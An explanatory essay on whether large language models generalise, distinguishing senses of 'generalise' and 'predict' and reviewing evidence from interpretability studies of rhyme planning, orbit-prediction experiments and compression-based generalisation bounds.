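# Do large language models generalise? What the word means and what the evidence shows

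## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to continue text, using very large amounts of it. It is usually then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. To generalise, in the loosest sense, is to apply what one has learned to cases one has not met before. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs do this, even when they accept the same experimental results, partly because they mean different things by "generalise".

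To some people, it seems obvious that LLMs generalise, because users get sensible replies every day to questions nobody has asked before. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, points out that a user can phrase a query in a completely new way, or misspell it, and still get a correct response. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go much further and argue that current LLMs have general intelligence if individual people do.

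Others think that models generalise badly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks cope with new cases that resemble their training data but tend to break down outside that range, and he repeated the argument in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (Communications of the ACM). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (Dwarkesh Podcast). The harshest critics call LLMs "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper co-authored by the linguist Emily Bender. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the phrase suggests that the models produce text only by combining information they have already seen.

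### How a model learns

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A large model can have more than a trillion weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Because the text already contains the correct answer, nobody has to label it, and the process can run over trillions of tokens.

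Pretraining produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions well. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good replies. They often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second network trained to approximate human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic checker that gives +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one. These checkers are very important for reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

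Each of these stages changes the weights, but in-context learning, the use of examples or facts given in the prompt, does not. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) gives an example in which an LLM is prompted with "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and replies 12. The model has to treat the task as a + b + 1 and then do that calculation. The paper counts this as evidence against the parrot view, though it also maintains that LLMs solve tasks by extending what their training data taught them. Both can be true here, because ordinary addition and adding one are both common in the training data, but the model has to combine them based on two examples.

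### How researchers test it

Suppose someone trains a model to add two whole numbers below 1,000. There are a million such sums, counting 12 + 35 and 35 + 12 separately. The experimenter picks half of them at random as the training set and keeps the rest as the test set. The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples come from, which here gives every sum the same chance. If the model gets the test sums right, it must have done more than store answers.

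Test questions chosen by a random split may not be new to the model. For example, 35 + 12 may be in the test set while 12 + 35 is in the training set, and a model that had merely stored the answer and ignored the order of the numbers would get it right. This is a small instance of contamination, the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. The problem is much worse for commercial LLMs. Van Duijn and colleagues note that pretraining data often includes a considerable share of the internet and that companies frequently don't disclose their sources, so an outsider can hardly tell which questions are new to the model. Makers of benchmarks, the standard tests in the field, commonly respond by keeping some of their questions private.

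Even a clean test measures performance, which is observed success on the test, but people usually want to know about competence, the general ability that the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with one student who passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety.

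Both students have counterparts among machines. Like the cheating student, a table of memorised sums would pass an addition test made up of sums in the table but could not answer any others. The anxious student's case is less familiar. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, whose experiments Millière and Rathkopf discuss, compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar. They asked it which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they also compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often revealed a sensitivity to grammar that the question missed, because answering the question also required skill at judging sentences explicitly. The same model can also fail when it has to answer at once but succeed when it can write out its steps. Millière and Rathkopf complain that LLM researchers consider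 the cheating student but overlook the anxious one. The complaint is fair, and it means that successes and failures both need interpreting.

One way to interpret them is to look inside the model. As it processes text, each layer of the network produces a pattern of activity, in effect a long list of numbers. Researchers call such a pattern an internal representation when it stands for some property of the input or the task. The adding model might have a pattern that appears whenever the units column produces a carry. Finding it would be weak evidence that the model uses it because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, one can decode a feature from a network even when that feature contributes little to what the network does. A causal intervention is a stronger test. The researcher changes the representation while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If the model relies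 on the carry pattern, suppressing it during 27 + 15 should change the answer from 42 to 32. If the answer stays at 42, either the model did not use the pattern or another part of the network did the same job.

### Two arguments

With these ideas in place, the case for saying that LLMs have a broad grasp of concepts can be put as a short argument.

1. Models do well on inputs that were absent from their training data.
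2. To do well on such inputs is to generalise.
3. To generalise is to grasp what a set of cases have in common and to apply it elsewhere.
4. So models apply concepts across domains.

Each premise sounds reasonable by itself, but "generalise" may mean different things in the second and third. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, trace the two usages to different fields. In machine learning, generalisation mainly means accurate prediction on new data, which makes the second premise true more or less by definition. In cognitive science, it commonly involves abstraction and concept learning, as when a child who has handled several cups arrives at the concept of a cup. In that sense, the third premise sounds like a truism. Ilievski and colleagues also distinguish the process of forming a general concept from examples, the concept that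 results, and the act of applying it to new data. A test score is direct evidence only of the last, but the argument depends on all three.

The argument still fails if "generalise" keeps the same meaning throughout. In the machine-learning sense, suppose that the sums in both the training set and the test set never require a carry to pass through a column, as one does in 457 + 543. A model could then get a perfect score with a shortcut that adds one to a column whenever the two digits immediately to its right total ten or more. For 457 + 543, the shortcut gives 900 instead of 1,000. Such a model generalises to unseen sums without having learned to add. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make a related theoretical argument in *Position* that some desirable qualities of LLMs do not follow from good statistical generalisation and need a separate explanation. In the cognitive-science sense,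 the third premise holds, but the second is now the point in dispute, because success on new inputs does not count as generalising until someone has shown how the model achieved it.

A defender can instead make the more modest claim that success is evidence of having concepts, though not the same thing. Chen and colleagues argue roughly this way. They observe that we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and that the evidence accumulates. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a large enough look-up table could in principle match any typed conversation with no intelligence at all. He thinks that what we know about how a system came about should affect what we infer from its behaviour. His objection seems right as a point about definitions, but it weakens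 the evidential claim less, because a table of stored training examples cannot explain success on substantially new inputs. The plausible alternatives to concepts are shortcuts like the one for carrying, and experiments can investigate whether a shortcut could have produced a given success.

The opposite argument starts from failures.

1. Models fail on simple inputs that anyone who had grasped the concept would get right.
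2. To fail on such inputs is to fail to generalise.
3. A system that fails to generalise only reproduces patterns from its training data.
4. So models only reproduce patterns, and apply no concepts.

Evidence that a model fails in some new cases does not show that it fails in all of them. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, varied a single simple problem in natural ways and found accuracy near 100% on some versions and near zero on others. The near-zero scores show a serious deficit, so the high scores don't prove a secure grasp of the problem. But the high scores do suggest that models can carry something over to new cases, unless those versions were in the training data. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* infers "some kind of an inability to generalize"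 from odd mistakes, but grants that LLMs manage tasks sufficiently close to their training, so its complaint is about how far models generalise. Some failures may also occur because the test obstructs an ability the model has, as an exam can for an anxious student.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" has no fixed meaning either. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that people make with it, including that LLMs are simple chains of token probabilities, that they use the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning, and that they lack any social accountability. An experiment could refute the first claim without bearing on the last. Chen and colleagues regard sceptical hypotheses as dogma when sceptics revise them after each new success. That criticism is sometimes fair, but a sceptic who meant something more demanding from the start has not revised anything.

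### Five senses of the word

Specifying which kind of generalisation is meant clears up much of this confusion. Five senses cover most of the dispute, though finer divisions exist, such as the taxonomy in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022). The adding model can illustrate all five.

1. Statistical generalisation is doing about as well on unseen examples from the training distribution as on the training examples: the model gets the withheld sums below 1,000 right.
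2. Out-of-distribution generalisation is doing well on inputs that come from a different distribution than the training examples: the model adds ten-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to three digits.
3. Rule generalisation is behaving as a rule requires in cases that simpler patterns fitting the same examples would get wrong: the model answers 1,000 to 457 + 543, although the shortcut fitted all its training sums.
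4. Cross-domain application is using one concept in settings that differ in surface form and subject matter: the model adds when the question concerns eggs from two farms or the two legs of a train journey, with no plus sign in sight.
5. Efficient learning from little experience is picking up a new task from few examples: the model learns to add in base eight after a handful of sums.

A model can generalise in one sense and fail to in another. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, tested models on addition and found that accuracy was close to perfect for numbers as long as those in training but collapsed for longer ones. The models generalised statistically but not out of distribution. A pocket calculator can add any numbers that fit on its display but cannot solve a word problem about eggs, whereas a bright pupil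 with shaky arithmetic may understand the problem and get the sum wrong.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) use the calculator to argue for a demanding standard. They define intelligence as solving a broad range of problems with a few ideas, adapted by analogy, and they consider this unproven for LLMs, however many separate capabilities the models have. Chen and colleagues reject at least the part of such a standard that concerns how much effort learning takes. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed one year. This is a sound argument about how well a model plays, but it leaves open how well the model would do at a game new to it.

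## What it means to say that a language model predicts

People on both sides of the dispute start from the fact that LLMs predict the next token. Some conclude that a model cannot grasp anything general. Others, including Ilya Sutskever, conclude that a good enough predictor must understand the world that the text describes. Both conclusions depend on what "predict" means, and the word has at least four senses here.

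### Four senses of "predict"

In a well-known riddle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but many people say 10. When an LLM receives the riddle followed by "The ball costs", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.7 to "10" and 0.3 to "5". A simple procedure then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text. This is next-token output, and nearly all LLMs run this way.

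A system that produces one token at a time could match any pattern of writing, including that of a novelist who plans every chapter. This is because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

"Predict" can also refer to next-token training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on existing text. The usual measure of error is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if p is 1, about 0.36 if p is 0.7 and about 1.20 if p is 0.3. Suppose that 70% of the training texts containing the riddle continue with "10" and 30% with "5". A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20, or about 0.61, which is the lowest possible. A model that gives 0.9 to the correct answer,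 "5", and 0.1 to "10" has a higher average loss, about 1.64, because log loss measures how well the model's probabilities match the text, including its mistakes.

Statisticians use "predict" more broadly, to mean estimating an unobserved value from observed ones. The value can be in the past. For example, one can predict what a house sold for last year from its size and location. The adding model predicts in this sense when it answers the withheld sums, and statistical generalisation means doing this well.

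Finally, predicting can mean forecasting, or deriving from a hypothesis what one should observe. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in about 1758, and its return supported the theory. An LLM can also make forecasts, for instance by writing that a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election. But that figure is different from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. For example, a good next-token predictor gives "flat" a high probability after "My uncle insists that the Earth is" without forecasting anything about the Earth.

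### What reinforcement learning changes

*Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) points out that "next token prediction" properly refers to pretraining. Reinforcement learning instead rewards high-scoring answers, and there is no actual next token to compare them with. If a checker gives +1 for "5" and −1 for "10", a model that answers "5" 30% of the time and "10" otherwise scores −0.4 on average. It gets the maximum average score of 1 only by answering "5" every time, although log loss on the human texts would heavily penalise that. After such training, the model still assigns a probability to each possible next token, but these probabilities no longer estimate what people would write.

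In an article summarised by the blogger Stephen Downes, Garrin McGoldrick compares two chess systems. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move with the best chance of winning, and learns partly from games it produced through its own exploration. Both output a move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second one a next-move predictor.

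The label is even less informative when developers connect a model to tools. Some of its tokens then act as commands, such as database queries, and the model receives the results as new input. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes next-token prediction in this setting as a way of carrying out a policy, a rule for choosing actions. It cites GeneGPT, a system that gave an LLM access to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a benchmark where LLMs without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

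Next-token training is an accurate but incomplete description of current models. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* reports some readers' objection that later training stages are extra layers on a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction. The objection is partly right, because pretraining comes first and everything later builds on it. In 2023 Sutskever described the later stage as communicating to the network what its developers want, not as teaching it new knowledge. But he was speaking before the first reasoning models, and a checker that rewards correct solutions can push a model well away from what its training texts contain.

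### "It only predicts the next token"

The sceptical argument is rarely set out in full. It seems to go like this.

1. An LLM only predicts the next token.
2. To predict the next token, a system needs to know only which tokens tend to follow which.
3. A system that knows only this has not grasped anything general.
4. So an LLM has not grasped anything general.

The claim that a language model predicts the next token is true as a description of its output. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan calls it "an engineering fact", and he finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

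The task of predicting the next token doesn't determine the method a model uses. Log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the right token, not on how the model computed it. A model that learns from the line "27 + 15 = 42" may store the line or add the numbers, and its loss on that line can be the same either way. A list of which tokens follow which would be of limited use, because most long prompts are unique and would have no entry in it. To predict what follows a new prompt, the model has to use something the prompt shares with the text the model was trained on, which may be a shallow pattern or a deep one.

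People make the same mistake less often about themselves. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but nobody infers that a person doing algebra is only reproducing. Astral Codex Ten calls the overemphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels" and argues that, on any level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a human is a predictor of the next piece of sensory data. Even if that theory of the brain is right, it would explain little about how people do algebra.

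The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that an LLM is more than a token predictor, because its developers first optimised it to predict tokens and then to answer questions and give advice. A sceptic who calls it "just" a token predictor needs a reason not to call it "just" a number cruncher, since it does nothing but linear algebra. If the reason is that developers optimised it to predict tokens, the later optimisation must count too. The philosophers compare the LLM to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds for children. They think WD-40 is still a water displacer, because its makers never reworked the basic product for the people who use it as a lubricant.

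This is a good argument about what LLMs are for. It is weaker as an argument about what they have learned, since a product's function can change while its chemistry stays the same. Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that token prediction alone cannot explain differences in what models can do. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone cannot explain why only the first can list the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s. A sceptic could answer that the training data explains this without concepts. Grzankowski and colleagues reply, in effect, that the model has learned a network of relations among tokens that gives sentences and paragraphs their structure. They compare ignoring this network to explaining evolution by genes alone, without the organisms that genes build. That seems right, but how general those relations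 are is an empirical question.

The training method still affects what a model learns. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes generating text token by token from training a model to predict each token from the correct preceding text. A model trained this way can fail even on new examples from the training distribution. For example, when a model trains on solved mazes, it sees the correct first turn and can then predict most later steps by continuing along the corridor, so it gets little practice at choosing the corridor. This weakness of next-token training affects particular tasks and doesn't show that predictors learn nothing general.

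### Planning a rhyme

Language models output one token at a time, but evidence from ordinary grammar suggests that they can plan further ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested models from the Qwen-3 family on such sentences. The smallest always produced "a", while a model with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Before the models produced the article, internal representations of the word "accountant" or its meaning, called features, were already active. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at producing "an".

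Writing a rhyming couplet requires looking further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had initially expected the model to improvise, writing plausible words until it needed a rhyme.

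They then intervened on these features. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended its line with "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed. When they suppressed the features for both candidate words and added one for "green" from another poem, the ending changed only if they did so at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so either the feature partly represents the animal, not just the word, or the scoring was slightly too lenient.

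Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. Other models seem to plan less. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models often pick a rhyme in advance but seldom write the line to lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering the rhyme at the line break works in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

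*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested four small models, each with at most 2.6 billion weights. In the most thorough test, Jacopin replaced a model's internal activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result holds, not a refutation. That fits with *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in larger models but not in smaller ones.

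The Haiku interventions provide a counterexample to the claim that a model that outputs one token at a time can plan only one token ahead. They do not show that next-token training produced the planning, because Haiku is a commercial assistant and had also been through later stages of training. Planning to end a line with "rabbit" also does not require a broad understanding of rabbits.

### The detective's last page

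Sutskever, by contrast, infers understanding from good prediction. In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes, he imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the criminal's name. Sutskever argued that one has to understand the story to predict that name well, and that better predictions mean better understanding.

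He thinks the example applies to text in general. In his view, text is "a projection of the world" (also reported in NVIDIA's *AI Opener*, 2023), and a network that compresses text well must represent whatever produced it. He pointed out that even networks trained only on text can tell that red is closer to orange than to blue. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it.

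A model can predict a detective novel very well on average without working out who the culprit is. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight suspects. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over the suspects has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, on the culprit's name, while a model that has solved the case has a loss near zero. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is about 0.00002 per token. A model can also do better than chance on the name without solving the case, for example by learning that authors like to pick an unlikely culprit, or by having read a review that gives away the ending.

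Sutskever could answer that training covers an enormous amount of text, and that once a model has learned the grammar and the clichés, further improvement has to come from predicting harder tokens, such as the murderer's name. This is plausible, and it explains why prediction can produce understanding. But it supports only the claim that prediction tends to produce understanding, not that it always does. The weaker claim also fits better with Sutskever's later complaint to Patel about how badly models generalise.

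### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Planetary motion makes a good test case because people could predict orbits accurately before they knew the law behind them. Johannes Kepler did so by treating orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, investigated whether a transformer, the kind of network behind most LLMs, would learn Newton's law from orbits.

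They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded each as a sequence of positions, 20 billion tokens in all. To turn the problem into next-token prediction, they cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a token. Their network had 109 million weights, which is tiny by LLM standards. On solar systems outside the training data, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

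Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had represented orbits in these terms, a little fine-tuning should have been enough for it to output the force. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on true forces, but its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands more solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, all wrong, and three left out the distance. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when they applied it to the predictions of a simple statistical method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

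That comparison favours the simple method, which started with exactly the right quantities. The force is also hard to infer from a planet's positions, because it depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. That network did no better, and its predictions implied a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

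They also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to give the size of the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor, although the training data surely included many physics texts that state Newton's law. The models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognise that the law applied as well as use it.

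Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced part of the failure to the design of the experiment. Each axis was divided into 7,000 intervals with separate tokens, so the network had to learn that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and its map of space was still distorted after training. They instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less accurately. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, as in Newton's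 mechanics, but they cover very little of the ellipse.

In this experiment, the networks that could use more positions were less Newtonian but made better long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of the world, and they describe fitting ellipses as effectively memorising the training distribution. That description seems too harsh, because a network that fits the right ellipse to an unfamiliar solar system has learned something general about orbits, though not what causes them. They also showed that one can read the force from the Newtonian networks' internal activity, but this does not establish that the networks use it or could apply it to a new task.

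The orbit experiment shows a gap in the detective argument, because a network needs only as much understanding as the easiest successful method of prediction requires. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every simulated planet followed an ellipse and a network could predict its path without any notion of force. In the same study, networks trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello then had to reconstruct the board, and they often got it wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. The training on moves did help with another task, raising a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

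Good prediction on new cases is therefore evidence that a model has found some regularity that holds beyond its training examples, provided the cases really are new. It does not show which regularity the model has found, and two models with equal loss can behave differently on other cases. To tell whether a network has learned Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law of gravitation, a researcher needs a case where the two give different predictions, such as a solar system with a planet heavy enough to pull its neighbours off their ellipses.

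## Doing well on unseen text from the same source

A model's training error is its average error on the examples it trained on. Its expected error is its average error over the whole training distribution, with each possible example weighted by its probability. The difference between them is the generalisation gap, and a model generalises statistically when this gap is small. If the adding model gets 1% of its training sums wrong and 3% of all sums below 1,000, the gap is two percentage points. A model with a small gap can still be bad. A model that answers 7 to every sum has almost no gap, because it gets nearly all sums wrong, whether or not it trained on them.

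Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, 2025) divide a language model's expected loss into three parts. The irreducible error comes from randomness in the text that no model could remove, like the 0.61 in the bat-and-ball example. The approximation gap is how far the model's training loss exceeds that minimum, and the generalisation gap is how much higher the loss is on new text than on the training text. They note that the generalisation gap tends to be extremely small compared with the other two, at least when a model sees its training text only once or a few times. So LLMs do generalise statistically, but it is harder to explain why they do and what follows from it.

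### A guarantee from short descriptions

Suppose that researchers fix a way of writing models down as strings of bits before they see any data, and that the trained model takes K bits. If the n training examples are independent and the loss on each lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance. The n training examples are a random sample, like the people in an opinion poll, and the chance that the model's error on them is more than t below its expected error is at most e^(−2nt²). But training chooses a model after looking at the examples, so it may choose one that fits them by luck. There are at most 2^K models with K-bit descriptions, so the chance that the examples understate the expected error of any of them by more than t is at most 2^K × e^(−2nt²). Setting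 this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the added term.

For a model with a description of 1,000,000 bits and δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is about 693,147 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so requiring 95% confidence barely changes the bound. With 100,000,000 examples, the added term is about 0.06, and a model with a training error of 2% has an expected error of at most about 8%. With 100,000 examples, the term is about 1.86. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it is useless because the error cannot exceed 1 anyway.

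The bound is much lower for a model that learns to add than for one that stores sums. A table of 500,000 training sums needs about 11 bits per answer, or 5.5 million bits in total, which makes the added term about 1.95. A program that adds might take 1,000 bits, which makes the term about 0.026. However, a high bound doesn't prove that a model fails to generalise, because a model with no known short description may still generalise.

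### The random-label experiment

Older explanations of generalisation looked at how flexible a whole family of models was, not at how briefly one could describe the trained model. They gave no reason to expect a family that could fit any labels to generalise well. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether neural networks were that flexible.

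In one experiment, researchers replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but got 86% on the test images. In a larger experiment with about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95% of the random labels.

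The network had the same size and flexibility in both CIFAR-10 runs, but the generalisation gap was 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other, so model size could not explain the difference. Nor could techniques for discouraging overfitting, because Zhang and colleagues had switched them off in both runs.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that generalisation never needed rethinking, because bounds based on description length already distinguish true labels from random ones. A random choice among ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so a model that reproduces random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images needs a description of roughly 166,000 bits. The bound then adds about 1.07 to the training error. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing, which is correct because random labels give a model nothing to generalise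 from. With the true labels, earlier work that Wilson cites compressed a network with millions of weights enough to guarantee an error of at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

Wilson seems right that the theory could accommodate the experiment. But the bound does not explain why training finds a model with a short description when so many others fit the examples equally well. Wilson suggests that the vast majority of weight settings that fit the data also generalise. Larger networks also seem to compress better, and Wilson calls the reason "a fascinating open question".

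### Bounds for language models

Tokens in running text are not independent, so the bound does not apply to them directly. An article about Paris uses the name many times, and after "The capital of France is" the next token is nearly certain. A thousand tokens from one article therefore provide less information about text in general than a thousand tokens from different articles. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) derives a bound for a simplified kind of text in which this dependence effectively divides the number of tokens by a penalty factor.

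One remedy is to treat whole documents as the examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* and obtained the first informative bounds for LLMs. Log loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so they capped it by mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction. They also needed a very short description of the model, because there are far fewer documents than tokens. To get one, they trained a 124-million-weight model in a heavily compressed form.

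Their bound for this model was 12.12 bits per token (a bit is about 0.69 of the units used for log loss above), while guessing evenly among all tokens gives a loss of 15.62. An ordinary model of the same design did much better on held-out text, with a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, so the guarantee applied to a model of little practical use.

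Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to treat tokens as the data points instead, even though each token depends on those before it. For a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, stored at 2 bits per weight, they obtained a bound of 4.28 bits, compared with 14.97 for guessing. However, the bound covers only freshly drawn next tokens for contexts in the data used to compute it. They argue that a model still has to generalise to predict these tokens well, because most contexts allow many continuations. That is reasonable, but new contexts matter most to users.

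The same study bears on the claim that a language model needs to know only which tokens tend to follow which, because the researchers also computed bounds for simple tables of that information. The best bound for a table was 10.5 bits, using one preceding token. With four preceding tokens, the table became so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits. The bound for a small GPT-2 model that used up to 1,024 preceding tokens was 7.6 bits.

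Later bounds are tighter and improve as models grow. Finzi and colleagues studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. With typical values, the training loss is about 2.9 bits, and their bound puts the loss on new tokens at most 2.6 bits higher.

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) shortened the descriptions by recording how to train a model instead of recording its weights. A student model generates candidate training texts, a teacher model trained on real data selects among them, and the description lists only the selections. Each selection takes few bits to record when the student resembles the teacher. The resulting descriptions took about 1 bit per weight, and less for larger models. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and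 then got worse, as one would expect if the model was starting to memorise. The bound applies only to the student model.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) instead measures a model's complexity by its internal features. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes an LLM's activity with a few features at a time from a large dictionary, and counted the features that were ever active. This gave a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 for guessing. However, they fixed the model before drawing the 70,000 test sequences, so the simple formula for a model chosen in advance applies. That formula would add less than 0.1 bits to the measured loss, whereas their complexity term adds about 7.

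Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that the simple bound is tighter, but defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalises. The explanation looks weak for GPT-2, because 24,399 of the 24,576 features in its dictionary were active. The number of active features therefore reflects the size of the dictionary more than any tendency of the model to use few features.

Testing a model on held-out text gives a much better estimate of its expected loss than any of these bounds. The compression bounds also give a reason for the small gap between training loss and expected loss. The model has a short description, which it would not have if it had merely stored its training text.

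### Memorising and generalising at once

A model can both memorise and generalise. English speakers know "went" by heart, but they also apply the regular rule to new verbs, as in "googled". Zhang and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on images with only some of the labels randomised. The networks fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and still did better than chance on the test images, although their test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

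An LLM has memorised a passage when its weights encode that passage strongly enough to make it a very probable output. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, stress that the weights hold statistical relationships rather than storing text as a database does. For some works, these relationships are strong enough to regenerate the text. Researchers commonly test for memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens of a training text and checking whether it produces the next 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

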